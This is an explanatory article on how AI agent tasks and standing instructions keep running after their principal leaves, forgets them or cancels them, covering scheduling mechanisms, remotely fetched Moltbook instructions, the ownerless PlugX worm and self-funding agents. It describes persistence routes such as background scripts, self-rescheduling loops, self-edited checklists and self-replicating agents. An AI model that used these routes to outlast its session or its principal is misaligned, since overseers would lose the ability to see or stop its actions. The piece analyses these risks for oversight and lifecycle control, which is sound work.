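# Delegated AI tasks and standing instructions that outlive their principal

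## What does it mean for an AI task to outlive its principal?

An AI task outlives its principal when it can still act after the person, organisation or agent behind it has stopped operating, left or lost track of it. The task might be a nightly report, an inbox filter, or a job that watches a price and buys. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because people hand work to AI agents largely so that they can stop thinking about it, and a job that runs unattended looks the same whether or not anyone is still keeping track of it.

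### Agents, instances and sessions

An AI agent today is usually a large language model plus the software around it, which engineers call a harness or, more loosely, an agent framework. The model alone can only produce text. The harness turns that text into actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and returns the results to the model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. The harness often also supplies memory, timers and the ability to start other agents.

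A model instance is one continuous run of the model over one context (the instructions, conversation and results it is working from), and it ends when the context closes. A session is the period in which a user and an agent program stay connected and share a context. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to the company's coding agent, sessions are independent, and each new one starts without the conversation history of the last. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company on the problem that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

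A model that forgets everything can still leave work behind, because the work can be stored outside the model. Claude Code saves each conversation to a file on the user's disk. At the start of a session, it loads the user's file of persistent instructions and the opening part of the notes that earlier sessions saved. According to *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's hosted service keeps the log of events outside the program that calls the model, so if that program crashes, a new one can read the log and resume from the last event. *Long-running agents*, documentation from the hosting company Cloudflare, describes such an agent as something that "exists continuously but runs intermittently". Its stored data and schedules survive a restart, but anything held only in working memory is lost. According to *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), a user can even replace the model and move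 the agent from a laptop to a server, and still treat it as the same agent.

AI tasks that outlive their principal run mainly on two kinds of stored text, standing instructions and scheduled jobs. A standing instruction is one that an agent follows repeatedly or until further notice. A scheduled job is a prompt or command that a timer starts at set times. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, standing orders define what the agent may do, and "automations" define when it does it. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* describes these orders as a grant of "permanent operating authority". Its list of what the user should write into each order covers the scope, the triggers, the points that need human approval, and the rules for stopping to ask for help, but not an end date.

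The principal is the person, organisation or other agent on whose behalf an agent does a task. Reid and colleagues limit the word to humans and organisations. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, also allows a machine in the role. When one Claude instance sends instructions to others, it has the same role towards them as a business customer or a user. The wider sense suits delegated tasks better because agents start other agents, and a helper agent's principal may be an instance that lasts a few minutes.

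### An hourly price check

Suppose an employee in a purchasing department asks an AI agent to check a supplier's price every hour and reorder when it falls below the company's limit. The agent creates a scheduled job and confirms it, and the employee closes the laptop. Over 30 days, the job runs 720 times. If each run starts a new session, 721 model instances work on the task, including the one that set it up, with no memory carried over between them.

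The employee is there when the job begins and may check the first run. After that, each run involves only a timer, a new instance, the stored sentence and the supplier's website. An hourly job runs 720 times in 30 days. That period contains about 22 working days, so with an eight-hour day some 176 runs fall in office hours. The other 544, about three quarters of the total, happen outside them, even when the employee still works there and still cares about the price.

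A principal who is still at work may not be present when a task runs. Anthropic offers cloud "routines", stored prompts that run without the user's own machine and have no approval prompts during a run. Its constitution also tells Claude to assume, unless the context indicates otherwise, that the operator (the business or developer that built the service) is not a live participant. Scheduled jobs normally run unattended, so the absence of a person during a run doesn't show that the job has been abandoned.

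The job also shows little activity. If each of its 24 daily checks takes one minute, the job runs for 24 minutes a day, and for the other 98 per cent of the time there is no running process to find. While the price stays above the limit, each run reads the price and exits, so months could pass without an order, an invoice or anything else to remind the employee that the job exists.

The instruction "Reorder when it falls below our limit" is also ambiguous, since it could mean once or every time. If the price drops in the evening and stays down for ten hours, and no run records its order, ten instances in turn will each place one, whereas an employee who was watching would have stopped the second.

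How long this can go on depends on where the job runs. In Claude Code, a job that belongs to a session stops firing when the user closes the terminal, unless the user has moved the session to the background. A recurring job of this kind also expires after seven days, or about 168 runs of the price check. Anthropic's *Scheduled tasks* says this limit "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". For more durable jobs, Anthropic points users to its cloud jobs, which don't depend on any session. So the same instruction can commit the company to a week of checks or to an indefinite number, depending on a setting the employee may hardly have noticed.

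### How a principal can be gone

The instance that created the job ends first, usually within minutes. This hardly matters for the price check, because the employee remains as the principal. It matters more when the principal was itself an agent. An instance that starts three helpers and then finishes may leave them working for an assigner that no longer exists, without the human further up the chain knowing about them.

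The user may simply close the session. Some frameworks expect this. In *Prime Agent* (2026), a background program holds the session, so it keeps running after the user disconnects. The user can then easily forget about it, which leaves no trace. *Orphaned agents*, a practitioner's guide, lists four ways for an agent to lose its owner without anyone resigning: the owner changes teams, the company cancels the project, the company reorganises the team, or everyone forgets. The guide argues that only one of the four produces a notice from human resources. That claim rests on experience rather than a count, but it fits the price check well enough.

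Then the employee may leave the company or die. Large organisations have some procedures for when employees leave. Microsoft's identity system requires each agent identity to have a human "sponsor". When the sponsor leaves, the system reassigns the role to the sponsor's manager, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* describes this transfer as silent unless administrators have set up notifications, so a manager can inherit the price check without learning that it exists.

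The fullest treatment of a principal's death is speculative. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, imagine agents on a blockchain that earn money, pay for their own computing and carry on after their owners die, lose their keys, or belong to an online collective that loses interest. "No key expires, no contract lapses," they write of the moment of death. Their paper is design fiction about an invented technical standard dated 2035, though it draws on a real system, Spore.fun, whose agents have held their own wallets since 2024. The same problem arises without a blockchain, because a timer fires in the same way whether the employee is on holiday or dead, and somebody else has to tell the two cases apart. Reid and colleagues leave it to legal scholars to settle what follows when an agent outlives its human principal and no accountable person remains.

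A task can also continue when its principal is present and attentive but no longer wants it done. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) construct a case in which a controller receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the access token and sees the local process exit. But a remote queue has already accepted a message from the task, and a worker elsewhere can still turn it into a completed transaction. Similarly, an employee in the purchasing department could cancel the job at 10:05 and still receive a delivery because the ten o'clock run had already passed on its order.

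### Attention, authority and purpose

These situations feel different because being "gone" covers three separate losses. Attention means that somebody looks at what the task is doing and would notice if it went wrong. Authority is the right to act for the principal. It is distinct from the ability to act, which depends on a credential, a key or token that lets software use an account, and a credential may go on working long after the right has ended. Purpose is the principal's reason for wanting the result. For the price check they come apart like this:

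| What has happened | Attention | Authority | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instance that set up the job has ended | Present if the employee still looks | Stands | Stands |
| The employee has forgotten the job | Gone | Stands | Usually stands |
| The employee has left or died | Gone until a successor looks | Unclear until someone renews or withdraws it | Stands if the company still needs the parts |
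| The employee has cancelled, but an order is already on its way | Present | Withdrawn | Gone |
| The company has dropped the product | Possibly present | Stands until someone withdraws it | Gone |
| An agreed end date has passed | Possibly present | Ended | May well stand |

An owner's attention to a task can lapse by plan. One of OpenClaw's sample standing orders has the owner review every social media post for the first 30 days and gives standing approval after that. This is a sensible way to build trust in a new assistant, but it gives the agent the most freedom once the owner no longer reviews each post.

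Authority can also end by design, as a safeguard. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, requires every grant of autonomy to include a shutdown timer, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. Any agents it has delegated work to must operate under the same scope and respect a request to stop. In the price check, the timer would end the orders on a fixed date even if the warehouse still needed parts and the employee was still watching. The document doesn't measure whether models follow these rules.

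Purpose is the hardest of the three to see from outside, since a job that no longer serves its purpose runs exactly like one that does. Microsoft's scheme makes an agent's "owners" responsible for running it and its sponsors accountable for its purpose and for whether to keep it. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes three preferences a user could have about an agent that has finished its task. The user could forbid it to remain, let it remain but start nothing unasked, or let it start things within its original task. After the first successful reorder, the strictest preference would remove the price checker, the middle one would leave it available but end the hourly checks, and the loosest would let it keep checking this supplier but not others. All three preferences depend on someone being able to tell when the task is complete, which the employee's sentence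 doesn't make clear.

### Orphaned tasks and dormant agents

An orphaned task can still act even though its principal has stopped, left or lost track of it. A dormant agent no longer acts but still has working credentials. The forgotten price check is an orphaned task because it runs every hour and can spend money. If the employee had deleted the schedule but left the agent's purchasing key valid, the agent would be dormant. It would do no harm until somebody found and used the key.

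Security writers often blur the distinction between orphaned and dormant agents. NHIMG's *Orphaned Agent*, a glossary entry from a group that trains people to manage software identities, defines the orphan by its missing human owner and describes it as more than an unused account because it can still act. NHIMG elsewhere warns that a dormant agent stays dangerous for as long as its token or key remains valid. *Orphaned agent detection and remediation*, an unofficial checklist for administrators, counts an agent as orphaned if its owner has left or if nobody has used it for 90 days. That 90-day test would never catch the price check, which runs 24 times a day. The remedies also differ, because revoking the key deals with a dormant agent, while an orphaned task may also have helpers at work or orders in transit.

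How much this matters depends on how often it happens and on whether such a task amounts to goal persistence, the continued pursuit of one outcome over time with the means adjusted to circumstances. The measured frequency depends heavily on which of the two conditions a survey counts. Goal persistence matters because some arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe rely on systems that hold an objective for a long time and work around obstacles to it. The price check has served one objective through 720 runs, but no instance of the model has held that objective for longer than a minute, and the task as worded never adjusts its means. If the employee had instead typed "keep us supplied as cheaply as you can", run 400 might switch to a different supplier because run 399 had left a note that the first was out of stock. It would then be much harder to say whether anything in the arrangement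 had a goal.

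## How does an instruction keep running after the session that issued it has ended?

An instruction keeps running because software outside the model stores its text and sends it to a new model instance when a timer or other event triggers a run. The instance that first received the instruction is no longer involved. Products differ in where they store the text, what starts the next run, whose accounts the run can use and what ends the series. Depending on those choices, the employee's price check could last a week, pause every evening when the employee closes their laptop, or continue for years.

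### Loops, desktop tasks and cloud tasks in Claude Code

The simplest of Claude Code's three kinds of scheduled job is a loop. The user types a command with an interval and a prompt, and the program repeats the prompt inside the open session. Each run is part of the same conversation, so the price check could use details the employee gave at the start, such as the price limit. According to Anthropic, a session can hold up to 50 scheduled jobs at once. A recurring job expires after seven days, running one last time before it deletes itself. Closing and resuming the session does not restart the seven days, and a user who wants more time has to cancel the job and create it again. Claude creates and deletes these jobs with its own tools, so a prompt could presumably include the renewal as a step, which would make the limit better at stopping forgotten loops than loops designed to last.

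If the user gives no interval, Claude chooses the delay after each run, anywhere from one minute to one hour. A loop with a fixed interval continues until something stops it, even if every run finds nothing to do, but a self-paced loop continues only if the model schedules another run. If a run neither schedules another nor stops the loop, Claude Code schedules one extra run about 20 minutes later, and the loop ends if that run doesn't schedule another either. A self-paced loop can therefore end because the model left out the scheduling step, or last the full seven days because the model keeps scheduling runs.

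A loop keeps running after its terminal window closes only if the user has moved the session to the background. A user who has reconnected to such a session can disconnect again by pressing Ctrl+C twice. This does not stop a self-paced loop that is waiting for its next turn, although Ctrl+C stops whatever is running in most terminal programs. To stop the loop, the user has to press Escape before disconnecting.

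Desktop tasks, the second kind, keep their prompt in a file on the user's computer and start a new session for each run. They have no seven-day limit, but according to Anthropic they run only while the desktop app is open and the computer is awake. When the computer wakes, the app checks the last seven days and makes up only the most recent missed run of each task. An employee whose laptop is awake only in office hours would get about a quarter of the hourly checks, plus a catch-up run on most mornings. These checks would miss a price drop that began and ended overnight.

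Cloud tasks, which Anthropic called routines for a time and now calls scheduled tasks, don't need an open session or the user's computer. Anthropic keeps the prompt in the user's account and starts a new session on its own servers for each run, at most once an hour. The same dialog also schedules tasks for Claude's ordinary chat service, so people who don't write code can set them up too. Each run acts under the user's name, so code changes carry the user's GitHub identity and messages go out from the user's linked accounts. By default, a new task can use every outside service the user has connected.

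Anthropic's guide lists no end date for recurring cloud tasks. A task turns off automatically after 72 hours without a working connection to GitHub, the service that holds the user's code, and it pauses while the subscription is paused. An organisation's administrators can also switch the feature off for all members. Otherwise, the task keeps running. It belongs to one person's account and isn't shared with colleagues, so whoever takes over the employee's work will not find the price check among their own tasks.

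A stored prompt carries less authority than a live request. The new instance receives it as its assignment but cannot treat it as approval for anything the run does, because the timer shows only that an authorised session on the account saved the text earlier. In April 2026, Anthropic listed cloud tasks as running without permission prompts. Now a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, normally allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need the user's consent. If it blocks too many, the run stops and waits for a person to answer, so a forgotten task's run may never finish.

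A cloud version of the price check could also run 720 times in a month without reading a price, and still appear to work. The default network settings let a run reach package registries, cloud providers and common development sites, so it probably couldn't access the supplier's website. The history would still mark each run as a success, because that label means only that the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure. The blocked request would appear in the run's transcript, which nobody would have a reason to open.

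### OpenClaw's heartbeat and scheduled jobs

OpenClaw's scheduler is part of the Gateway, a program that stays running on the user's machine or a server. OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains that the Gateway keeps jobs and their history in a database, so schedules survive a restart, although no jobs run while the Gateway is off. A one-off job deletes itself once it has succeeded. The scheduler disables a recurring job after repeated errors and notifies the owner, but one that keeps working has no default end date. When a user archives a session, OpenClaw disables the jobs bound to it, and restoring the session does not turn them back on.

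For much of 2026, OpenClaw also had a heartbeat, a regular wake-up at which the agent checked whether anything needed doing. In April, the default interval was 30 minutes, or an hour for users with certain Anthropic logins. The default prompt was an instruction to read a checklist file called HEARTBEAT.md, follow it, and reply with a fixed code if nothing needed attention. The checklist was an ordinary text file that the agent could edit if the user asked. A user could also extend the prompt with an instruction to replace the checklist whenever it became stale, and from then on the agent could rewrite its own standing instruction.

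The program skipped the wake-up when the checklist file was empty, but when the file was missing, the agent woke anyway and the model decided what to do. A user who deleted the file to stop the heartbeat would have left it running with less guidance than before.

By November, OpenClaw had retired the heartbeat as a separate feature. *Heartbeat migration* describes a tool that converts each old heartbeat into an ordinary scheduled job. New installations get one such job, called Proactive check, which also runs every 30 minutes. Its checklist is now in an attached private note that OpenClaw calls scratch. During a run, the agent can change its own job's note but not those of other jobs. If the user deletes the Proactive check, restarting the Gateway does not bring it back.

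The conversion also removed a check that mattered for abandoned agents. In October, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the program skipped routine wake-ups when it could find no owner to message. Since the conversion, it runs anyway and handles the missing recipient afterwards as a delivery failure. The older rule was a weak safeguard because it tested only for a configured address, so a dead owner's account would have passed for as long as it still accepted messages.

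When a user asks for much the same job several times, an OpenClaw agent offers to make it recurring. It states the schedule in plain words, and after the user confirms, it creates the job and runs it once as a test. Until August 2026, an experimental feature also extracted follow-ups from conversations and delivered them through the heartbeat, so a user could acquire a standing task without giving an instruction. OpenClaw's *Automation* records the feature's removal and advises users to create explicit jobs instead.

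### One run of the price check

Suppose the employee's agent runs on OpenClaw, and the price check is what OpenClaw calls an isolated job, with a separate session for each run. The ten o'clock run goes as follows:

1. The scheduler in the Gateway finds that the job is due. No model is running yet.
2. The Gateway opens a new session with a blank transcript. According to OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*, it carries over settings such as the user's choice of model, but nothing from earlier conversations.
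3. The Gateway assembles the text for the model. This includes the stored prompt, the job's note if it has one, and the agent's workspace files with any standing orders. The model also learns that nobody is present to clarify or approve anything.
4. A new model instance reads this text and uses a tool to open the supplier's page.
5. If the price is above the limit, the instance replies with a code that means "no message", and the Gateway sends nothing. If the price is below the limit, the instance places the order through the purchasing tool and writes a report, which the Gateway delivers.
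6. The Gateway records the run in the job's history, closes any browser tabs the run opened and works out the next start time. The instance has ended.

The prompt, the schedule, the job's note, the workspace files and the history are all still there at eleven o'clock, as is any order the ten o'clock run placed. The transcript may stay on disk, but the next instance doesn't receive it, so it can't use anything the ten o'clock instance worked out but didn't write down.

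The employee's instruction, "Reorder when it falls below our limit," makes sense in a conversation where the employee has just stated the limit. An instance in a fresh session doesn't have that number, so it must search for one, guess, or report that it cannot continue. For this reason, *Automate Anything with Cron*, Nous Research's guide to another agent framework called Hermes, says that prompts for scheduled jobs must be "completely self-contained." OpenClaw reduces the problem for jobs that a user creates in a chat, because those runs read the last part of that chat by default. An Anthropic cloud task starts with only the saved prompt.

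The same gap causes the duplicate orders when a low price lasts all night. If the eight o'clock run writes "order placed, awaiting delivery" in the job's note, the nine o'clock instance reads it before acting and can avoid ordering again. But that instance has little else to go on. If the order failed after the eight o'clock run recorded it, every later run would also not reorder, and the warehouse would run short.

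An experiment on live agents suggests that the text loaded at the start matters a great deal. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Timers started each agent about 400 times, or once every 25 minutes. When the researchers changed only the file describing an agent's personality, the average length of its posts and comments ranged from 9 words to 261. Each personality had only one agent, so chance could account for some of that spread, though the agent that wrote the least was the one whose file told it to speak rarely. These agents also kept more between runs than the price check does. OpenClaw kept each agent in one long session across all the timer firings and compressed the older part into a summary whenever the session filled up.

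Permissions also carry over. When an agent creates a job, OpenClaw limits the job to the tools the agent had at that moment, and the agent cannot add more later. A job that a human operator creates without naming any tools gets all of them. If the first run needs approval for a command and the employee answers "Always allow", OpenClaw stores that answer for later runs, so one click can cover the other 719 runs. The instance may also delete the job if it is no longer needed, but it would have to work that out from the text it is given.

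### Background commands

Some tasks continue without any schedule in the agent framework. An agent that can run commands can start a script that fetches the price every hour and saves it to a file, then leave it running. Closing a terminal normally sends the programs started from it a signal to quit. The standard Unix command nohup makes a program ignore that signal, and a tool such as tmux keeps a terminal open on the machine after the user disconnects. The script then runs until it finishes, someone stops it or the machine restarts. Resuming the old session is not a reliable way to find out whether the script is still running. Claude Code, for example, restores a resumed session's unexpired jobs but does not restart background commands that were running when the session ended.

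In OpenClaw, when a background command finishes, the agent starts a new turn in the conversation that launched the command. According to the October documentation, this happens even if the heartbeat is turned off, because the heartbeat setting controls only the regular wake-ups. The new turn can last up to 48 hours by default, while a routine heartbeat had a default limit of at most ten minutes. During that turn the agent can start another command, which can trigger another turn when it finishes. This chain could go on for a long time without appearing in any list of scheduled jobs. Users can prevent it with a separate setting that stops finished commands from waking the agent.

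Schedulers can also run commands without calling a model. In OpenClaw, such a job times out after ten minutes by default. Hermes users can ask the agent for one in a chat, and the agent writes the script and schedules it. The price check could therefore begin as a conversation with an AI agent and continue as a plain script, which a search for running agents would not find.

### Agents that wait for events

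A timer is only one way to wake an agent. On Cloudflare's platform, a sleeping agent has no running process. A web request, a user opening a connection, a call from another program, an alarm or an incoming email can wake it. The platform then loads the agent's saved data, passes it the event and unloads it after about two minutes without activity. If the price checker had its own email address, a newsletter from the supplier could start a run years after the employee had left.

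An agent that wakes after a long wait has lost its earlier reasoning, and Cloudflare describes three ways to rebuild it. The developer can give the model the whole saved conversation again, which is simple but means processing all of it each time. Before it sleeps, the agent can save a short note on what to do if the result is good and what to do if it is bad. Or it can keep a structured plan with the current step marked, which Cloudflare considers the most robust option. With a plan, a new instance can learn that it is on the third of seven steps and that that step's result has just arrived.

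One of Cloudflare's code samples shows how easily an agent can end up waiting indefinitely. The agent submits a video for processing and schedules a check on its progress. If the video is neither complete nor failed, the check schedules another. The delay between checks grows to ten minutes and stays there, with no maximum number of attempts. If the video service never reported either outcome, the agent would keep checking 144 times a day. A developer could add a limit in one line, but developers often copy teaching examples like this unchanged.

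A user can also set a Claude Code cloud task to start whenever a colleague proposes a change to the code or another program sends a request with the task's secret token. Each event starts a new session. A task with only event triggers has no next run time, so its owner can't see in advance when it will act again.

### Agents started by other agents

A run can also hand work to helpers. A one-off helper returns a result and ends. The price check might start three of them to compare three suppliers. OpenClaw keeps the parent run's session available, and holds back its interim reply, until all the helpers have finished and their results have been delivered. The instance that started the helpers can finish before they do, and the framework still has a record of where to send their results.

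On Cloudflare, a persistent helper agent has its own stored data and schedules, and it can work while its parent sleeps. The helper has no separate alarm. The agent at the top of the chain holds the alarm, and when it goes off, the platform wakes that agent and passes the call down to the helper. The helper's schedule therefore depends on the parent's stored record, not on the parent being active. If a purchasing agent created a persistent helper for each of 20 suppliers and each helper checked hourly, the helpers would run 480 times a day in total, and they would continue after the conversation that created them ended.

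### Instructions from someone else's server

In the cases so far, the user, the agent or a developer working for them wrote the stored instruction. On Moltbook, the agent stores only a pointer, and the site supplies the instruction. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), Moltbook's installation file instructed OpenClaw agents in early 2026 to add an item to their heartbeat checklist. The item has the agent fetch a file from Moltbook's server and follow it if 30 minutes have passed since its last visit. The user agrees to this once. After that, whoever controls the file on the server can change what the agent does without accessing the user's machine.

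The researchers used 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to identify six changes between late January and early March 2026, and compared activity on the site before and after each. In February, Moltbook capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and their average first-day actions fell 88 per cent, from 32.9 to 4.0. Around 1 March, a redesigned checklist told agents not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell 48 per cent, from 33,868 to 17,616. Vaguer advice, such as encouraging agents to upvote good posts, had little effect until it became a step in the checklist.

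The March result is better evidence of whether agents follow the file, since a server can enforce a cap whatever an agent has read. But there was no control group, and the researchers had only four days of data after the change. Daily posts had also risen sharply from about 12,200 after another rule change in late February, and the March fall reversed only part of that rise.

According to Wilson and colleagues, Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. An agent that still had the Moltbook item on its checklist would then have taken its instructions from a site with a new owner, even though the user had changed nothing. The end of OpenClaw's heartbeat did not necessarily remove the item either, because the conversion tool can import the old checklist into the new job's note.

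Even so, of the 53,809 Moltbook agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7 per cent did neither in the last two days of the 40-day study. Zerhoudi and colleagues could observe only posts and comments, so they would have counted an agent as stopped even if it still fetched the file every half hour without posting or commenting.

By default, the mechanisms compare as follows:

| Mechanism | Where the instruction sits | What starts a run | Whose access it uses | What ends it by default |
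|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code loop | The user's session | A timer, or a delay the model chooses | The session's | Seven days from creation; closing the session stops it sooner |
| Claude Code desktop task | A file on the user's computer | A timer, while the app is open and the computer awake | The user's files, settings and connected services | Nothing, if it recurs |
| Claude Code cloud task | The user's Anthropic account | A timer, a web request or a GitHub event | The user's GitHub identity and connected services | Nothing, if it recurs, but 72 hours without GitHub turns it off |
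| OpenClaw scheduled job | The Gateway's database | Usually a timer | The tools that the job's stored policy allows | Success, if it is a one-off; repeated errors, if it recurs |
| Background command | The running program | The agent or user who launches it | The computer account that launched it | Its own completion, or a restart of the machine |
| Sleeping agent on Cloudflare | The agent's own database | An alarm, request, connection, call or email | Whatever the developer gave it | Nothing |
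| Spawned agent | The parent's request, or the helper's own database if it is persistent | The parent, and later the helper's own schedule | Whatever the parent or developer passed on | Delivery of its result, if it is a one-off; otherwise nothing |
| Moltbook checklist | Moltbook's server, with a pointer on the user's side | The agent's regular wake-up | The agent's Moltbook account and its other tools | Nothing, while the pointer and the server both remain |

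## What does a task need to go on once nobody looks after it?

An unattended task needs six things to keep working: a timer or other trigger, a machine, a working credential, access to a model, money to pay for these, and a target that still exists. Other people supply nearly all of them, usually for their own reasons. If any one is lost, the work can stop even though the task still exists.

| Support | Who usually supplies it | How it fails |
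|---|---|---|
| Timer or trigger | The agent framework or the vendor's scheduler | The job expires, the session closes, or the program is off |
| Machine | The user, the employer or a cloud company | The laptop sleeps, the server's lease runs out, or IT retires it |
| Credential | The principal, whose accounts the task uses | It expires, someone revokes it, or a website bans the account |
| Model access | A model company, under the principal's plan | The account reaches a usage cap, or the company withdraws the model |
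| Money | The principal or the employer | The card expires, the budget runs out, or someone cancels the plan |
| Target | A third party, such as the supplier | The website closes, moves or blocks the agent |

When the employee who set up the price check leaves, none of these has to fail right away. The company's card is still charged for the subscription, the vendor keeps its scheduler running for all its customers, and the supplier wants its website to stay up. Unless someone closes the employee's account, the check can keep running even though nobody maintains these things for its sake.

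The principal has the least control over the target. An AI agent called sami, which started in March 2026 with $600 and the task of supporting itself, submitted four pieces of code to a project offering bounties worth $375 in total. Its post *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget* (2026) reports that the project's page had disappeared by the fourth day. A scheduled job in that position would keep trying to open the missing page.

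### When only the timer still works

The timer is the simplest of the six supports and can easily outlast the others. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes on its own small website, describes a computer whose scheduler started four agent jobs a combined 24 times a day. From 24 October until 2 November 2026, the company supplying the model for three of the jobs rejected every request because the account had reached a usage cap. Over those nine days the scheduler started the three jobs 182 times, and none of the runs finished. The fourth job lost three runs, moved to a second model provider and completed 28.

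No alarm went off. The scheduler kept working, and a watcher job that used no model kept reporting success every half hour. Runs normally emailed reports and published blog posts, but a run that can't reach a model does neither, so the only sign of failure was their absence. The first run after the rejections stopped found the gap because it began by checking the scheduler's log. Three days later, the same cap caused another 16 runs to fail over 20 hours, and again nobody noticed until a run got through.

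This is an agent's account of its own outage, and outsiders can no longer check the count because the log keeps only about two weeks of entries. The figures are consistent, though, since hourly runs from eleven o'clock on the first day to seven o'clock on the last total 213, which is also the sum of 182, 3 and 28.

The jobs also resumed without anyone repairing them. When the cap lifted, the next scheduled run worked normally and recovered a blog post that an earlier run had prepared on the first day of the gap but never published. Nine days without results are therefore weak evidence that a task has ended. A price check that stopped and restarted this way could place an order based on a nine-day-old note.

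The operator's machine now has a script that reads the log every hour and sends an email if three runs fail within three hours. Foma estimates that it would have sent an alert about four hours after the first failure. But the script depends on the same scheduler, so it can't report that the whole computer has gone down. It also helps only if somebody reads the email, and an orphaned task may have nobody to do that.

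Empty runs can also use up the budget for useful ones. In *Week 1* (2026), sami reports that its first heartbeat woke it every five minutes when there was nothing to do, which used 85 per cent of its budget. A few days later, sami put the cost of each start at 73 cents, so 14 starts used $10.22, about half the day's allowance, before any work began. Even an empty run costs money, because the agent reloads its notes at every start.

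### A worm whose operators left

Unlike the price check, some programs have nobody behind them. The best counts of these come from malware, because security researchers measure it. Groups linked to Chinese intelligence have used PlugX, a program for controlling other people's computers, for more than 15 years. According to The Record's *PlugX malware infections more than 170 countries*, a group that researchers call Mustang Panda made it able to spread through USB drives in 2020.

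The resulting worm starts when a user opens an infected drive and clicks on what looks like an ordinary icon. It shows the user their files, copies itself to the computer and sets itself to restart automatically. It then infects other drives that people plug in, and contacts a control server to wait for commands. In *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*, a report for the security company Sophos, Szappanos described outbreaks from Papua New Guinea to Ghana. The samples all contacted a single internet address.

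In September 2023, nothing answered at that address. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) describes how the security company Sekoia took it over for $7 and was soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second. In six months, more than 2.5 million IP addresses in over 170 countries contacted Sekoia's server, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day. The number of computers may differ from these figures, because a home connection may change its IP address many times in six months, which inflates the larger figure, and a whole office can share one, which lowers both.

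The worm could keep spreading without its operators because its victims supplied almost everything it needed. They provided the machines and electricity, and they triggered new infections by plugging in drives. It needed no account, no model and nobody to pay a bill. After the server was lost, the worm received no new commands but kept copying itself.

It also left the server's address open for someone else to take over. The worm encrypted its messages with a key whose first part was in the program and whose second part came from the server, so an infected computer could not tell a new owner of the address from the old one. Aimé and Meslay point out that anyone who acquired the server could send the computers any command. An AI agent that fetches its instructions from a web address, as the Moltbook agents did, has a similar weakness if the address lapses and a stranger registers it.

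The researchers found two ways to clean the infected machines. A single reply from the server could trigger the worm's own command to delete itself, but this would leave the USB drives infected. A set of six replies could install a program that cleaned both the computer and any infected drive plugged in at the time, but this would mean altering files on strangers' property. Sekoia offered the capability to national authorities so that each could decide whether to use it on its own networks.

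French authorities took up the disinfection method, and Europol passed it to partner countries, according to Security Affairs' *PlugX malware disinfection operation*. In January 2025, Schneier noted a similar American operation in *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers*. Even so, Aimé and Meslay judged the worm "nearly unstoppable" because of how it spreads.

### Agents that hold their own money

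AI agents need more upkeep than a worm does, since each decision by a language model costs somebody money. Some developers have tried to remove the need for a payer by giving agents funds and a way to earn more. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, divide the route to full independence into four levels:

1. A human sponsor supplies everything, and closing the program or revoking its access ends it.
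2. The agent's expected income at least covers its model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Whoever runs its server can still switch it off.
3. The agent copies itself to new servers faster than anyone can take the copies down.
4. The agent also revises its own methods and code when conditions change.

They think fully self-sovereign agents are possible in the near term but accept that none exists yet. They base their view of the remaining difficulty partly on a test in which the best agents completed 2.5 per cent of freelance projects to a professional standard. That result dates from 2025, and models have improved so much since then that it is weak evidence of what an agent could earn now.

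The most closely studied attempt is Spore.fun, which launched in December 2024. Its agents run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that hides a program and its keys even from the machine's owner. Each agent issues a cryptocurrency token, promotes it on the social network X and rents computing power with the proceeds. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the agent may create offspring with slightly altered settings. An agent that does not reach the target within a set period, such as 14 days, destroys itself.

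Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, followed the agents' posts and transactions and interviewed the developers. The original agent had 13 descendants over four further generations. By 18 May 2025, just under five months after the launch, only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. The original is the strongest case of an AI agent funding itself for months.

It had a lot of human help. Its income came from people speculating on a token during a craze, not from customers paying for work. Automated traders bought up new tokens as soon as they appeared, and the developers had to write two rounds of defences before later generations could launch safely. Hu and Rong call these interventions crucial to the agents' survival. X could suspend the accounts at any time, and the developers kept a kill switch.

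The kill switch matters because later writing treats Spore.fun as proof that nobody can stop such agents. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) cites it as an example of agents with "no human able to reach in and stop them", although the paper shares an author with the earlier study. Hu and Long's own project lets people draft instructions for an agent to follow after their death, but it has only simulated such agents.

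Sami's finances are a more ordinary case. In a popular version of the story, which Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* relayed from a thread on X, a Japanese team gave six agents $600 each and walked away, five ran out of money, and sami survived by finding work. But the agent's own ledger, in samiopenlife's *the paper got rejected here is what it cost*, puts spending over 75 days at about $2,370 and income at $50. One site had banned the agent, another had suspended it, a third had frozen its account, and a marketplace for agent work had rejected all its bids.

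The figures are imprecise, because another post gives the same $2,370 for day 79. *What $15 a Day Buys You*, by samiopenlife, also describes a spending cap for Sami of $15 of model use a day, renewed each morning, which would come to only $1,185 by day 79. On either figure, the agent had earned less than 5 per cent of its costs and spent far more than its original $600, so somebody was paying for it up to day 84, when the last of these posts appeared. It may have earned more after that.

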